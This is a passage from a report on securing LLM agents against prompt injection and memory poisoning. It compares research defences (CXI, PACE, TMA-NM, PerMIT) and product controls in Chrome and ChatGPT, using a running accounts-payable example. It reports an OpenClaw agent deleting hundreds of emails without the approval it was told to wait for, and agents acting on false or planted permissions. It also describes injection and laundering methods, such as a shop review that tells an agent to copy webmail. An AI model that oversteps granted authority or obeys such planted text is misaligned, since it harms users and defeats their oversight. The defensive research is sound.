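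The third condition covers whether the action may happen at all and whether it may be repeated. CXI issues a one-time permission tied to the exact action and uses it up before the tool runs. Otherwise, text from an outsider could trigger a second payment in which every field is correct.

Santos-Grueiro tested partial versions of CXI on 20 attacks to see whether each condition mattered. A version that checked where each argument came from rejected 12 attacks. One with permissions for individual fields but no record of used permissions rejected 10, and one with that record but no field checks rejected 8. The full system rejected all 20 and still allowed six legitimate actions. The partial versions are simplified stand-ins for published systems, so the comparison can't rank CXI against those systems.

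In live tests on AgentDojo, agents ran 720 episodes and completed 199 tasks safely. Those figures combine six test conditions, so they don't show CXI's own completion rate. CXI admitted 204 actions, and Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorised field, effect or call getting through. Santos-Grueiro also observed none in a second test, in which agents worked on repairing code in 400 episodes.

| Outcome of the 400 repository episodes | Episodes |
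|---|---|
| Task completed safely | 231 |
| Software could not parse the model's output | 73 |
| No authorisation for the proposed effect | 61 |
| Change authorised and made, but task not completed | 35 |

These losses have different causes. The 73 parsing failures might shrink with a better model or a simpler output format. The 35 failed repairs are ordinary mistakes, which CXI isn't designed to prevent. The 61 unauthorised changes are harder to judge, because a narrow validator can reject sound repairs as well as harmful ones, and the total combines both. The results also lack a completion rate without CXI, which would show how much of the loss the controls caused. Even if the agent is safe, a company may not find it worth running if it finishes 58 percent of its tasks.

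Better prompts reduce the problem that CXI addresses but don't remove it. Open-weight models (models anyone can download) chose an unauthorised action over an authorised one in 196 of 300 cases when the researcher offered them both. A prompt that explained the field rules reduced this to 67.

CXI also requires a lot of preparation. The tested policies cover 149 fields across 24 types of external action. A first audit found 18 problems, half of them serious, including a policy that accepted ordinary text as approval. Santos-Grueiro fixed these, but the guarantee holds only if the policies classify every field correctly and no action can bypass the check. A company would need to write and check policies just as carefully for each tool it connects.

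### PACE: tracing influence and checking authority

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines two checks immediately before a tool runs. The path check traces where data came from. If untrusted or secret data could reach a harmful effect, it proposes cutting that path, usually by blocking the call. The effect check tests what the call would do against permissions that code derives from the user's authenticated request. The model's output cannot create or widen those permissions.

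They check at this late point because reviewing a tool in advance can fail to distinguish a safe version from a harmful one. Two email add-ons may have identical code, but one comes with written instructions to use a fixed template and the other with instructions for the model to copy a password into the message. If the review produces the same evidence for both, neither can be safely exempted from later checks on that evidence.

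PACE has two configurations. The one with formal guarantees keeps every cut the path check requires. Li and colleagues tested the other, which lets the effect check overrule the path check, makes some repairs without rechecking the repaired call, and lets certain low-impact calls through even when they exceed the user's authority or budget. The proofs therefore don't cover everything the tested system did.

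They ran PACE on eight benchmarks with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.8 27B. It had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14. Task completion fell by no more than three percentage points on any full benchmark. To see which check was responsible, they ran parts of the system on a smaller set of cases with Qwen. AgentDyn, in the last two columns, tests agents in changing environments.

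| Checks in use | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDyn attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% | 25.0% | 66.7% |
| Path check only | 0.0% | 13.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Effect check only | 0.0% | 64.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
| Full PACE | 0.0% | 67.2% | 0.0% | 33.3% |

The path check alone stops the attacks but also blocks most of the agent's work. On AgentDyn it proposed a cut in 5,842 of 6,647 recorded calls, and PACE never carried out a cut that changed only part of a call, so in practice the path check behaved like the whole-call rule at the start of this section. The effect check achieves nearly the same security and lets the agent complete far more tasks, which suggests that checking what the user authorised is more useful than checking whether untrusted text had any influence.

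The smaller set also qualifies the main result. Full PACE halved task completion on the set's AgentDyn cases, but lowered it by less than three points on the whole benchmark with the same model. The size of the drop evidently depends a great deal on the task.

Li and colleagues also tested rival systems. When attackers had altered the descriptions of tools, their attacks succeeded between 8.8 and 46.4 percent of the time against Progent, depending on the model, and at most 2.7 percent of the time against PACE. Progent's policy model reads the tool descriptions and assumes they are trustworthy, so this test breaks one of its stated assumptions. The comparison should still be read with caution because PACE's designers adapted the rival systems themselves. Their AgentDojo results for CaMeL, with attack success as high as 36 percent, are far worse than the near-zero rates that Peters-Gill and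 colleagues measured.

Unlike IntentCap, PACE has been tested against attacks that adapt to it. An automated search for effective injections succeeded on 21 of 30 targets without a defence and on none with PACE. With so few targets, the true success rate against PACE could be as high as about 11 percent, and the search used only one model and at most 50 attempts per target.

### The payment, field by field

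A company could apply these ideas to the accounts assistant without adopting any one system in full. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to pay the newest invoice, which is for 1,840 euros. The assistant is allowed to read the whole invoice. The table shows which source decides each part of the payment.

| Part of the payment | Source that decides | What the invoice may contribute |
|---|---|---|
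| The order it settles | List of open purchase orders | An order number, if it is on the list |
| Payee's account | Supplier register | Nothing |
| Amount | Purchase order, minus earlier payments | A figure up to the sum still owed |
| Reference text | Invoice | The text itself |
| Approval above 5,000 euros | The employee | Nothing |

For an order o, the payment service then checks three conditions:

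account = register(supplier(o))

0 < amount ≤ ordered(o) − paid(o)

amount ≤ 5,000, or the employee has approved this exact payment

Under these rules, the false invoice for 4,000 euros gains the fraudster nothing. Code looks up the account from the order, so the money can go only to the real supplier. The fraudster might get the company to pay that supplier early, but a later invoice for the same order would then fail the second condition. That condition also blocks payment on a reminder or on a second invoice for a delivery the company has already paid for in full.

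The payment reference needs its own rule, because a reference written by the model could leak data to the supplier. The harness should copy the text from the invoice unchanged and limit its length. In CXI's terms, the reference is opaque data, which is included in the payment but not followed as an instruction. If a bookkeeping agent reads the bank statement next month, it has to treat the reference as untrusted text again.

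The words "Approved by the finance director" on an invoice for 7,200 euros have no effect, because only the employee can fill the approval field. The employee should approve the account and the amount together, because approving "the invoice" would leave unclear exactly what the assistant may pay.

The second condition depends on an accurate record of what the company has paid. Two copies of the assistant might read the same balance and both pay. Zhou and Zhang recommend reserving part of a shared limit before acting, with the check and the reservation done in one indivisible step. If a payment times out, the bank may still have made it, so the sum should stay reserved until the bank confirms what happened. Any repeated attempt should carry the same identifier so that the bank can recognise it.

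These rules still don't stop a dishonest supplier who cites a real order for a delivery that never took place, because the company is in effect relying on the invoice to determine whether payment is due. The company could require a delivery record from its own warehouse instead, but someone first has to recognise that whether payment is due is a separate decision.

### Settling a choice and widening a grant

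The register may decide which account the assistant pays, but that doesn't mean it may decide whether the assistant can pay at all. Zhou and Zhang illustrate this distinction with a user who allows an agent to send a report to a partner company's contact. A trusted directory identifies the contact as Alice. Sending her the report is within the user's permission, which covered whoever the contact was. A retrieved document then contains an instruction to copy the report to Bob as well. Adding Bob would widen the permission, because it didn't include him.

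Settling a choice requires suitable evidence, such as a directory for identifying somebody. Widening a grant requires authority, which even a perfectly accurate document may lack. If Bob does need the report, the document still couldn't authorise sending it to him.

With G for the calls that the grant allows and G′ for those allowed after the decision, the difference is:

settling a choice: G′ ⊆ G, and the source is suitable evidence for that choice

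widening the grant: G′ ⊄ G, and the source has authority to change the grant

Progent's solver can distinguish the two cases because it compares the same kind of sets. But it accepts every narrower policy, so a false invoice could determine the choice of account. IntentCap and CXI also restrict which source may determine that choice.

The accounts assistant's grant covers payments only to accounts in the register. The line "we have changed banks" on an invoice is therefore a request to widen the grant, even though it looks like a routine detail. The invoice can give someone a reason to check, but only a person with the right to change the register can add the new account. If the assistant could edit the register, a fraudster would need only one extra step, getting the assistant to add the account before paying it.

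The boundary between settling a choice within a policy and widening the policy isn't always fixed. Zhou and Zhang note that a user can authorise some adaptation in advance, for example by letting an agent follow a manager's task list within a limited set of actions. A new task on that list then settles a choice within those limits. In Progent, Alice's email widened the policy because the first policy allowed nothing beyond finding the email. A user who had approved a set of possible tasks beforehand wouldn't have needed to approve one of them again. A broader grant means fewer interruptions, but it also means that more of the agent's behaviour depends on the task list and on anyone who can alter it.

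Zhou and Zhang test the distinction on a source that may answer only yes or no. An agent has a confidential draft and asks, "Is this draft approved for external release?" Fides could let this one-bit answer into the context without blocking later actions, yet a "yes" may lead the agent to send the entire draft outside the company. Restricting the answer's format limits how much the source can communicate, but not what it may decide.

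Suppose the accounts assistant holds a draft contract and a supplier writes that "your purchasing manager has approved sending us the draft". The assistant uses a quarantined model to determine from the email whether the draft is approved. The model outputs yes, which is a fair reading of the email, but the harness then wrongly treats this report of an approval as an actual approval. IntentCap's rules would block this because a tool result can't fill the approval field. CXI would require a reference to a real approval in a trusted record, and PACE would check for permission in the employee's authenticated request.

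The same one-bit answer can be harmless elsewhere, depending on what the harness allows to follow from it. If the assistant asks whether an email contains an invoice, for example, a false "yes" leads only to checks against the order and the register. Even a genuine "yes" from the purchasing manager authorizes a release only if the company has given that manager the right to release contracts, and only for the version of the draft the manager saw.

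## What happens when approvals and rules are kept in an agent's memory?

A purchasing manager may approve the release of a contract on Monday, but the assistant may not send it until Thursday. Until then, the system needs a record of the approval. In many agents that record is only text, such as the earlier conversation, a summary of it, or a note in memory. Many agents also store rules like "ask before paying a new supplier" this way. If the text is wrong or missing, the agent behaves as though someone had changed its permissions.

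### Rules that exist only as text

Suppose an employee types "ask me before you pay a new supplier" into the conversation. Like the operator's instruction to pay only registered accounts, this rule has no counterpart in the harness, so it works only while the sentence is in the context and the model follows it. The assistant can lose it in several ways:

- After forty invoices, compaction replaces the conversation with a summary that keeps the amounts and omits the sentence.
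- The summary shortens the rule to "check new suppliers". The assistant finds the supplier in the register, treats that as the check, and pays.
- The assistant saves the rule in memory, but a later search for notes relevant to "this week's invoices" doesn't return it, because the wording is too different.

None of these produces an error message. The assistant pays a new supplier 3,000 euros, and the log shows an ordinary payment.

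A case from February 2026 may be an example, but no independent source has confirmed the cause. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval, but it deleted hundreds. In a post that Willison quotes, Yue said her large inbox had triggered compaction, which lost her instruction. TechCrunch reported in *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* that it could not verify what happened. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, the agent later wrote that it remembered the rule and had broken it. This is poor evidence of whether the agent had lost the rule, because Yue's question had just restated it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as still unsure whether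 she had missed an old instruction to "be proactive". Whatever the cause, her rule was only a sentence in a chat, and the agent was technically able to delete email without her approval.

The agent then wrote the rule into its memory file. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that this file survives compaction, unlike the chat. A rule stored there is harder to lose, but the model can still ignore it.

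### Approvals that nobody gave

Memory can also contain permissions that no one granted. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, study how this happens without an attacker. The error is "endogenous" because the agent itself misreads its history, saves a false permission, and later acts on it.

Their benchmark, EAL-Bench, covers procurement, cybersecurity and finance. Each test runs as follows:

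1. A model called the writer reads a company's message history, which has 5 to 18 parts. It contains permissions, changes and withdrawals, mixed with remarks from people or systems that have no right to grant anything.
2. The writer produces a memory. It either reads the whole history at once or updates the memory after each part without seeing the earlier parts again.
3. Another model, the executor, receives only this memory and a request, and chooses an action.
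4. A hidden ledger, which is ordinary code, replays the valid permissions and determines whether the action was authorised.

In one history, a buyer may spend up to 6,000 dollars on lunches and coffee from a caterer. An amendment then limits this to lunches. Later, an entry in the purchasing software lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The entry doesn't change what the buyer may purchase, but the writer adds reception refreshments to the stored permission. When someone requests refreshments for 6,000 dollars, the executor places the unauthorized order.

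The benchmark measures separately how often a false permission forms and how often the executor acts on it. For requests that the ledger denies, the two combine as

P(false permission and action) = P(false permission) × P(action | false permission)

When the writer updated a structured memory in steps, it recorded false permissions for up to 45.4 percent of unauthorised requests. Once a false permission was in memory, executors acted on it in 99.0 percent of trials. When Cerruti and colleagues replaced the faulty memory with a correct one and changed nothing else, only 1 of 390 trials led to an unauthorised action.

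The table shows the share of unauthorised requests that the executors carried out. The last column shows the share of legitimate requests they carried out.

| How the writer kept the memory | Procurement | Cybersecurity | Finance | Legitimate requests, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text, whole history at once | 0.7% | 0.9% | 2.5% | 97.4% |
| Free text, updated in steps | 16.5% | 6.1% | 22.0% | 90.2% |
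| Structured records, whole history at once | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 95.9% |
| Structured records, updated in steps | 26.6% | 10.5% | 45.9% | 94.5% |
| Structured records, rebuilt from the history every three parts | 5.6% | 6.6% | 0.7% | 96.0% |

Updating the memory in steps causes most of the harm, because early mistakes carry forward and can't be checked against the original messages. Structured records are easier to audit than free text, but here they led to more unauthorised actions.

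In procurement and finance, writers mostly mistook a restatement of a permission for a new one. In a separate set of procurement histories, false permissions formed for 0.5 percent of unauthorised requests when nobody repeated an outdated permission, and for 17.5 percent when the history contained two repetitions. In cybersecurity, false permissions usually arose because the software rejected a writer's malformed record of a withdrawal, which left the old permission in force.

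An agent's own log can also mislead it. When Cerruti and colleagues fed the executor's decisions back into the history, writers created 171 permission records that cited only those log lines, compared with 4 in a control group that received neutral lines. Unauthorised actions rose by less than three percentage points, but after three rounds the share of legitimate requests carried out was 14.3 points lower than in the control group. The accounts assistant might similarly read "referred payment to employee" in its log as a standing ban on paying that supplier.

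These figures describe an agent whose memory is its only source of permissions. A well-designed payment service would check the ledger, but the executor's tools didn't. The histories are also synthetic, and none of the seven writers came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so a company shouldn't expect the same rates in its own systems. The replacement test is still strong evidence about the cause, since it changed only the memory.

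### What it costs to clean up the memory

Cerruti and colleagues tried several defences on the structured memory that writers updated in steps, including source filtering, which keeps a permission record only if every source it cites had the right to grant permissions. Filtering reduced unauthorised actions from 23.5 to 7.3 percent, but it also reduced legitimate actions from 93.1 to 53.2 percent because it deleted valid permissions that cited a colleague's message. Some false permissions survived because their sources were genuine and only the scope or validity was wrong.

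In another design, the writer only extracts changes to permissions, and code keeps the permissions up to date. Unauthorised actions fell from 23.4 to 9.3 percent, and legitimate ones fell from 93.0 to 68.6 percent. The code applied the changes correctly, but the writer missed some of them. Legitimate actions are blocked if the writer misses a new permission, and an old permission stays active if it misses a withdrawal.

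Telling the writer to record only what an authorised person had approved reduced unauthorised actions to 8.5 percent in procurement and 11.8 percent in finance, without any drawback. In cybersecurity it nearly doubled them, from 10.5 to 20.4 percent, because more writes failed. Periodic rebuilding had the best balance overall but used up to three times as many input tokens. Its results also depended on timing. In one procurement test, the rate of unauthorised actions was 2.5 percent when the rebuild came after the misleading messages, and 48.1 percent when two more updates followed the rebuild.

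### A false approval against a warning

Han (2026), in *Weighing the Envelope*, tested whether a clear warning would outweigh a false approval in an agent's memory. The test used a harmful tool that claims to report a computer's status but runs an attacker's commands. Han kept the tool and the user's ordinary request the same, but varied whether the tool carried a warning label and what the memory contained about authorisation.

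The label required the model to inspect the tool's code before using the tool, and not to use the tool if the code was unavailable. According to the false memory, the user had already approved the tool and no further review was needed. In another condition, a sentence before the memory stated that past records were unverified and didn't count as authorisation.

The main experiment had 900 runs across three agent programs and three models. Its measure, semantic breach, counts every run in which the model didn't refuse, even if another safeguard then stopped the tool. For a second harmful tool, the table shows how often the attack succeeded completely.

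| What the model read | Semantic breach, first tool | Complete success, second tool |
|---|---|---|
| No warning label | 90.6% | 100% |
| Warning label | 9.4% | 0% |
| Warning label and false approval in memory | 61.7% | 60.0% |
| The same, with the statement that past records are unverified | 4.4% | 1.7% |

The false approval undid most of the label's protection, and one sentence restored that protection. But the models differed: GLM could follow the label over the memory, while DeepSeek and MiniMax followed the memory.

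The corrective sentence helps, but it can't replace a permission check because it is also text that the model may weigh differently next time. It applies to every record, so an agent that kept genuine approvals in memory would have to distrust those too. Han recommends such labels as one layer alongside permissions, sandboxes and human review.

### Poisoned memories in later sessions

In Han's experiment, the false approval was already in memory. In memory poisoning, an attacker plants such text, usually through an email, document or web page that the agent reads while working. The agent saves the text in one session and acts on it in another, perhaps weeks later, when it looks like the agent's own knowledge.

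Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested this on five personal assistant agents with four language models. In their main example, an email gives a supposed new address for a colleague. The assistant stores the address and uses it when the user later asks to write to that colleague. On average, about 98 percent of the planted messages ended up in memory, and about 60 percent affected the agent's later behaviour.

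The first figure is so high largely because agents with long-term memory tend to save every interaction. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, measured an average success rate of 50.46 percent on two other agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, counting an attack as successful if the planted content reached memory. Agents that saved and retrieved more readily were easier to poison. The paper identifies compaction as one route into memory. The prompts that control compaction typically don't ask the model to separate trusted from untrusted sources, so a summary may drop the employee's rule and keep the stranger's claim.

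*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compares memory systems over longer periods. It uses 155 task sequences built from AgentDojo's four environments. Of these, 93 stay within one environment, 31 mix all four, and 31 begin with a long history of harmless conversations. The poison appears once, in a tool result. Every later session starts with a fresh context, so the poison can reach it only through memory.

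The benchmark has two measures of lasting harm. Behavioural reach is the share of sequences in which the agent does what the attacker wants in at least one later session. Task-level reach is the share of all later tasks in which this happens. If an agent misdirects an email in one of ten later tasks, the whole sequence counts towards behavioural reach, but only that one task counts towards task-level reach.

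All five memory systems that Yang and colleagues tested were vulnerable to poisoned notes, though to very different degrees. An automated search for more effective attack text, tailored to each system, increased attack success by about 2 to 31 percent. Yang and colleagues also distinguish poison that stays in the original note from poison that the agent copies into new notes as it works. Deleting the original doesn't remove those copies.

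Torres and colleagues propose a defence called AM-Sentry, with three levels of strictness for what the agent may save and an optional screen for what it retrieves. They tested it against GhostWriter, an attack they designed themselves, and report that it greatly reduced successful attacks with very little effect on the agent's ordinary work. Dash and colleagues found that existing defences against prompt injection only partly protect against memory poisoning, because a planted fact may not contain a suspicious instruction.

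### Moving approvals out of the context

The most direct remedy is to stop using memory as the record of what the agent may do. For the accounts assistant, this could work as follows:

1. The company turns the rule about new suppliers into a condition in the payment service. If the company has never paid this supplier, the service requires an approval.
2. The employee gives the approval on a separate screen that shows the supplier, account and amount.
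3. The harness stores the approval in a database that the model can't edit, with the employee's identity and an expiry time.
4. Before paying, the service looks for a valid approval of this exact payment.
5. It marks the approval as used, so the assistant can't rely on it again.

The assistant may still keep a note that the employee approved the payment. The note helps it plan, but a false or outdated note can't release any money. If compaction deletes the rule about new suppliers from the conversation, the check is unaffected.

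Zhou and Zhang's protocol, SUDP, takes a similar approach. It ties the user's approval to a standard description of one operation. A separate program holds the credentials, checks the approval and carries out only the matching operation.

In step 2, the person has to enter approvals in the database directly. If the harness instead asked a model to find approvals in ordinary conversation and enter them, the missed withdrawals and misread remarks seen in EAL-Bench would return.

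Some rules are too vague to enforce this way. "Be careful with suppliers who have overcharged us" requires judgement, so it has to stay as text. The company can add a firm limit to guard against the worst outcome, such as requiring approval whenever an invoice exceeds the purchase order.

### Keeping the origin with each memory

Notes will still influence what the agent proposes, so the harness needs to know where they came from. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes a harness that records each memory's content, origin, scope, time of writing and permitted use. The harness determines the origin from the channel the content arrived through, never from its wording. Content from the user or a trusted tool may support actions, the agent's own notes may inform its answers, and content from untrusted sources cannot be used to justify an action.

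An attacker can try to disguise the origin in ways that Louck calls laundering:

- The agent summarises an untrusted page in its own words, and the summary looks like the agent's own conclusion.
- A trusted tool receives untrusted text and returns it in its output.
- Several planted items repeat the same claim and appear to confirm each other.

Louck's system, TMA-NM, prevents the first two by carrying labels forward as information-flow control does, so summaries and tool outputs stay as untrusted as their least trusted source. Louck calls a defence D non-malleable if no laundering step τ can raise the trust level of a memory x:

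D(τ(x)) ⊑ D(x)

Suppose the assistant saved the fraudster's account number last month and now proposes to pay it. TMA-NM checks the proposal in this order:

1. It takes the value that matters for security, here the account number.
2. It looks for untrusted memories that led to this value. If there are none, it allows the payment.
3. If there are some, it looks for at least two independent trusted sources that support the value, such as a company register and a confirmation from the bank. Repeated emails don't count.
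4. Otherwise, it requires a fresh approval from the user for this tool, account and amount. The approval works once.
5. Without such an approval, it refuses.

In tests with eight models, laundering attacks succeeded up to 68 percent of the time against other kinds of defence but never against TMA-NM, which still completed all legitimate tasks. The comparison is less informative for systems modelled on CaMeL and Fides, because Louck's versions protect a single session and assume the memory is clean.

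Checking origin alone doesn't solve the problem that EAL-Bench exposed. If an employee writes "no need to ask about Supplier A this week", the note still has a trusted origin after the permission expires at the end of the week. Cerruti and colleagues make the same objection to another origin-based system, because a permission from the right person can have the wrong scope or be out of date. An approval therefore needs an author, an expiry date and a link to any later withdrawal.

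### When nothing is copied

TMA-NM's check starts from the account number, but a planted memory can do harm without supplying any number. Suppose an employee has confirmed Supplier A's account and a payment of 1,840 euros. Later, someone plants a note with a false claim like the one in the dishonest supplier's invoice, that the same delivery has arrived again and the usual sum is due. If the assistant believes the note and pays again, the account and amount will both match what the employee confirmed, so a check that only compares values would find nothing wrong.

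*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets out two separate guarantees. Action Integrity requires each argument in a call to a sensitive tool to be something the user typed or an exact value the user has confirmed for that tool. Reasoning Integrity covers the agent's choices, including whether to make the call.

PerMIT protects those choices by applying the Dual LLM pattern to memory, so the planning model receives only placeholders for untrusted notes. If the planning model needs the text itself, a confirmation gate displays the exact content, its source and the user's original instruction. A person or another language model then accepts or rejects it. In slightly shortened form, Reasoning Integrity is

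DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⟹ Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂)

Here ρ₁ and ρ₂ are two runs that start alike and receive the same typed requests but may have different untrusted memories. DT is the complete record of what the gate displayed and what the verifier decided. Beh is everything the planning model did. If the displays and decisions are the same in both runs, the agent must behave the same way in both, so a planted note that never appears at the gate can't cause the second payment.

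Despite the guarantee, the verifier can still make the wrong decision at the gate. If it accepts the claim that another delivery has arrived, the note may influence the agent. PerMIT also lets the agent reuse a confirmed value with the same tool indefinitely. The confirmation isn't tied to a task, a time or the other values in the call, so the assistant could still repeat the 1,840-euro payment by mistake. TMA-NM's single-use approvals would be safer for payments if the harness required one for every payment, rather than only when an untrusted memory led to the account number.

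Jiang and colleagues observed no successful attacks in tests on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark for attacks that lie dormant in memory. They also extend the system to shared memories, where an entry becomes usable without further confirmation once enough users have accepted it. This may suit technical tips, but it wouldn't suit a supplier's bank details, because ten employees who find a new account number plausible may still lack the right to change the register.

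### What the proofs cover

Software has checked proofs for both designs. Louck used TLA+, a language for describing how a system can change from one state to the next, and ran a program that examines the possible states. Jiang and colleagues used Lean 4, which verifies each step of a mathematical proof.

| | TMA-NM | PerMIT |
|---|---|---|
| What the software checked | All 3,270 reachable states of a small model with three memories and at most two sessions, and that no single step from a safe state breaks the security rule | Both integrity guarantees for a single user, over interactions of any length |
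| What rests on written argument | The extension to any number of memories and sessions | The guarantees for shared memory |
| What has to be true | Every origin label is correct, and the attacker doesn't control the user's approval channel | Labels match the sources, stored content never changes, and the gate displays exactly what it releases |

Louck also proved that, in the small model, any defence that evaluates a memory by its wording or by an alterable record of how it was derived can fail. In the counterexample, the agent stores untrusted text, paraphrases it, and acts on it.

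The proofs apply to real software only if it behaves like the model. If the accounts assistant has a second payment tool that bypasses the gate, neither proof covers it. Like the labels, the proofs concern only where information came from and who authorised its use, not whether it is true.

### When someone loses access

Permission to read can expire just as an approval can. Suppose an employee in purchasing is allowed to read the steel contracts until the end of May. In April the assistant reads one and saves the note "steel brackets cost 30 euros each". From June the retrieval filter hides the contract, but the assistant might still answer from the note because it is a separate record.

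Zhou and Zhang list saved results that outlast access to their source among the problems that a check on the original call can't resolve. Information-flow labels help only if they stay up to date. If the harness stores a list of permitted readers with the note in April, that list still includes the employee in June. It is safer to store links to the sources and check current rights at every retrieval. For a person u, a note m and a time t, the rule would be

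u may read m at t only if u may read every source of m at t

The rule is sometimes too strict. If the contract and a public price list both give the price, the employee should be able to learn it from the list. But if the assistant calculated the price from a delivery note and a payment total, the employee needs access to both. The harness therefore has to record whether each source supports the assistant's note by itself or only in combination. Zhou and Zhang describe a system for delegated permissions, VERA, that uses the same idea when it withdraws access. An agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent chain of authorisation remains valid.

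Summaries are harder to handle because they mix many sources. If one sentence in a summary of forty documents came from the steel contract, the rule hides the whole summary. The harness could instead have a model rewrite the summary from the documents the employee may still read. That requires keeping the originals and doing extra computation, as periodic rebuilding did in EAL-Bench. Asking the model to delete the sensitive sentence from the existing summary would take less computation but be less reliable, since other sentences may depend on it.

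Work already in progress needs a further check. An email with the steel price may be waiting in a queue when the employee loses access, or a payment may be waiting when a manager withdraws the approval. Zhou and Zhang recommend reassessing such operations when they take effect, because the original check may be out of date. An email has to be reassessed before it is sent, since checking it afterwards can't recall it.

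The same links between notes and sources help after an attack. If the company discovers that a fraudster took over a supplier's mailbox in March, it can find every note that came from the fraudster's emails, including copies the assistant made later, and every payment that relied on those notes. Without the links, someone would have to search the memory for the false account number, and would miss any note that changed the assistant's decisions but didn't mention the number.

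## How do deployed products connect the two kinds of control?

Most of the systems described so far are research prototypes. Companies that sell agents need controls that customers will leave switched on, so they tend to combine a few firm limits with models that assess individual actions. Google's Chrome, OpenAI's ChatGPT and the coding agents Claude Code and Codex each link reading and acting differently. The Model Context Protocol, which connects many agents to their tools, barely links them.

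### Chrome: choosing sites for each task

Chrome has an agent, based on Google's Gemini model, that can click, type and move between websites for a user. Browsers normally keep websites apart by origin, which is roughly a site's address, so a shop's page can't read the email a user has open in another tab. An agent that works on both sites could carry data from one to the other. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google plans to extend this separation to the agent.

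In the full design, Chrome keeps two sets of origins for each session. The model may read content from read-only origins. On read-writable origins, the agent may also click and type. Chrome withholds everything else from the model, even an advert from another origin inside a page the agent is allowed to read. With R for the read-only origins and W for the read-writable ones, data can move only as follows:

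R ∪ W → W

The planning model, which chooses each action, can propose a new origin. A gating function then decides whether the origin is relevant to the task. This function never receives web content, so text on a page can't influence it directly.

A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether each action the planner proposes serves the user's goal. It sees only metadata about the action. If it rejects the action, the planner receives feedback and can try something else, or return control to the user after repeated failures. Parker names the Dual LLM pattern and CaMeL as partial inspirations. Unlike the planning models in those designs, Chrome's planner reads untrusted text, and only the components that check the planner are shielded from it.

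Google illustrates the agent with a user shopping for T-shirts. If one of the shop's customer reviews contained a prompt injection, the task might go like this:

1. The user asks the agent to put a T-shirt in the shopping cart. The planner proposes a clothing shop, and the gating function admits its origin.
2. The model reads the shop's page without the adverts from other origins.
3. The review tells the agent to open the user's webmail and copy the latest message into a new review. It comes from the shop's own origin, so the model reads it.
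4. The planner is fooled and proposes opening the webmail. A variant of the critic checks the new origin and rejects it, because email has nothing to do with buying a T-shirt.
5. The planner returns to the shop and proposes clicking "Add to cart", which the critic approves.
6. At the payment page, the agent stops and asks the user to complete the purchase.

A subtler review could still succeed by falsely claiming that every shirt except the most expensive one has sold out. The planner may then add that shirt to the cart, and the critic has no basis for rejecting the action because it serves the user's goal.

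To prevent leaks like EchoLeak, Chrome also allows the model to write only known, public web addresses. While the agent works, a classifier scans each page for injections. Chrome blocks actions based on content that the classifier flags, so what the agent reads can directly change what it may do. This works only when the classifier recognises the attack, and adaptive attackers have defeated most filters of this kind.

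Finally, Chrome asks the user to confirm before the agent visits any site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks. It also asks before signing in with a stored password, which the model can't access directly. For purchases, payments and messages, Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause", so this safeguard is less certain.

Unlike the full design, the first version tracked only the read-writable set, so it had no separate class of sites that the agent could read but not act on. In *Future Mode Part 2*, Berschadski (2026) describes the critic as part of auto browse, Chrome's feature for automating tasks, but doesn't mention a separate read-only set. Google runs automated attacks against the agent and pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for a verified breach. The two accounts explain why the design might work, but neither gives an attack success rate or cites an independent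 test.

Berschadski suggests that finance teams could have the agent log in to billing sites and reconcile invoices. The false invoice for 4,000 euros would be a hard case because the supplier's billing site and the company's bank are both relevant to the task, and paying a supplier fits the employee's request. Unless the company also gives the critic the supplier register, the main safeguard is the employee's confirmation, which helps only if the employee compares the account numbers.

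### Lockdown Mode: closing the ways out

OpenAI chose a blunter method for ChatGPT users who handle sensitive data. Its optional Lockdown Mode closes routes through which an attacker could receive data, rather than trying to recognise attacks. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the setting in February for several business, education and healthcare plans. In June, OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts and to business accounts that customers set up themselves.

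| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only |
| Images | ChatGPT can't fetch them from the web and may not show them in answers |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
| Code from Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | No network access |
| Files for data analysis | ChatGPT can't download them, but users can upload their own |
| Connected apps on personal accounts | No live access or changes that conflict with the protections |

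The browsing rule in ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode is a context control that also limits what the agent can do, as an action permission would. Fetching a live page can leak data in the address, so ChatGPT opens a copy from OpenAI's cache instead, and the request never reaches the attacker.

The injection can still reach the model. OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* warns that cached pages and uploaded files may contain injections that make an answer wrong. Data may also escape through apps that remain enabled, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques. The setting doesn't change ChatGPT's memory or the network access of Codex. If an employee uploads the false invoice and asks which account to pay, ChatGPT may still give the fraudster's account number, and the employee may then make the payment by hand.

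On company-managed accounts, administrators choose which apps and actions Lockdown Mode allows. OpenAI advises them to consider who could see the effect of each action. Even in a trusted app, it advises against allowing actions that change something unless administrators are sure an attacker can't see the result. Under this advice, the accounts assistant might save a comment in the company's own ledger but not email a supplier. Read-only actions carry less risk of sending data out, but they can supply the data an attacker wants.

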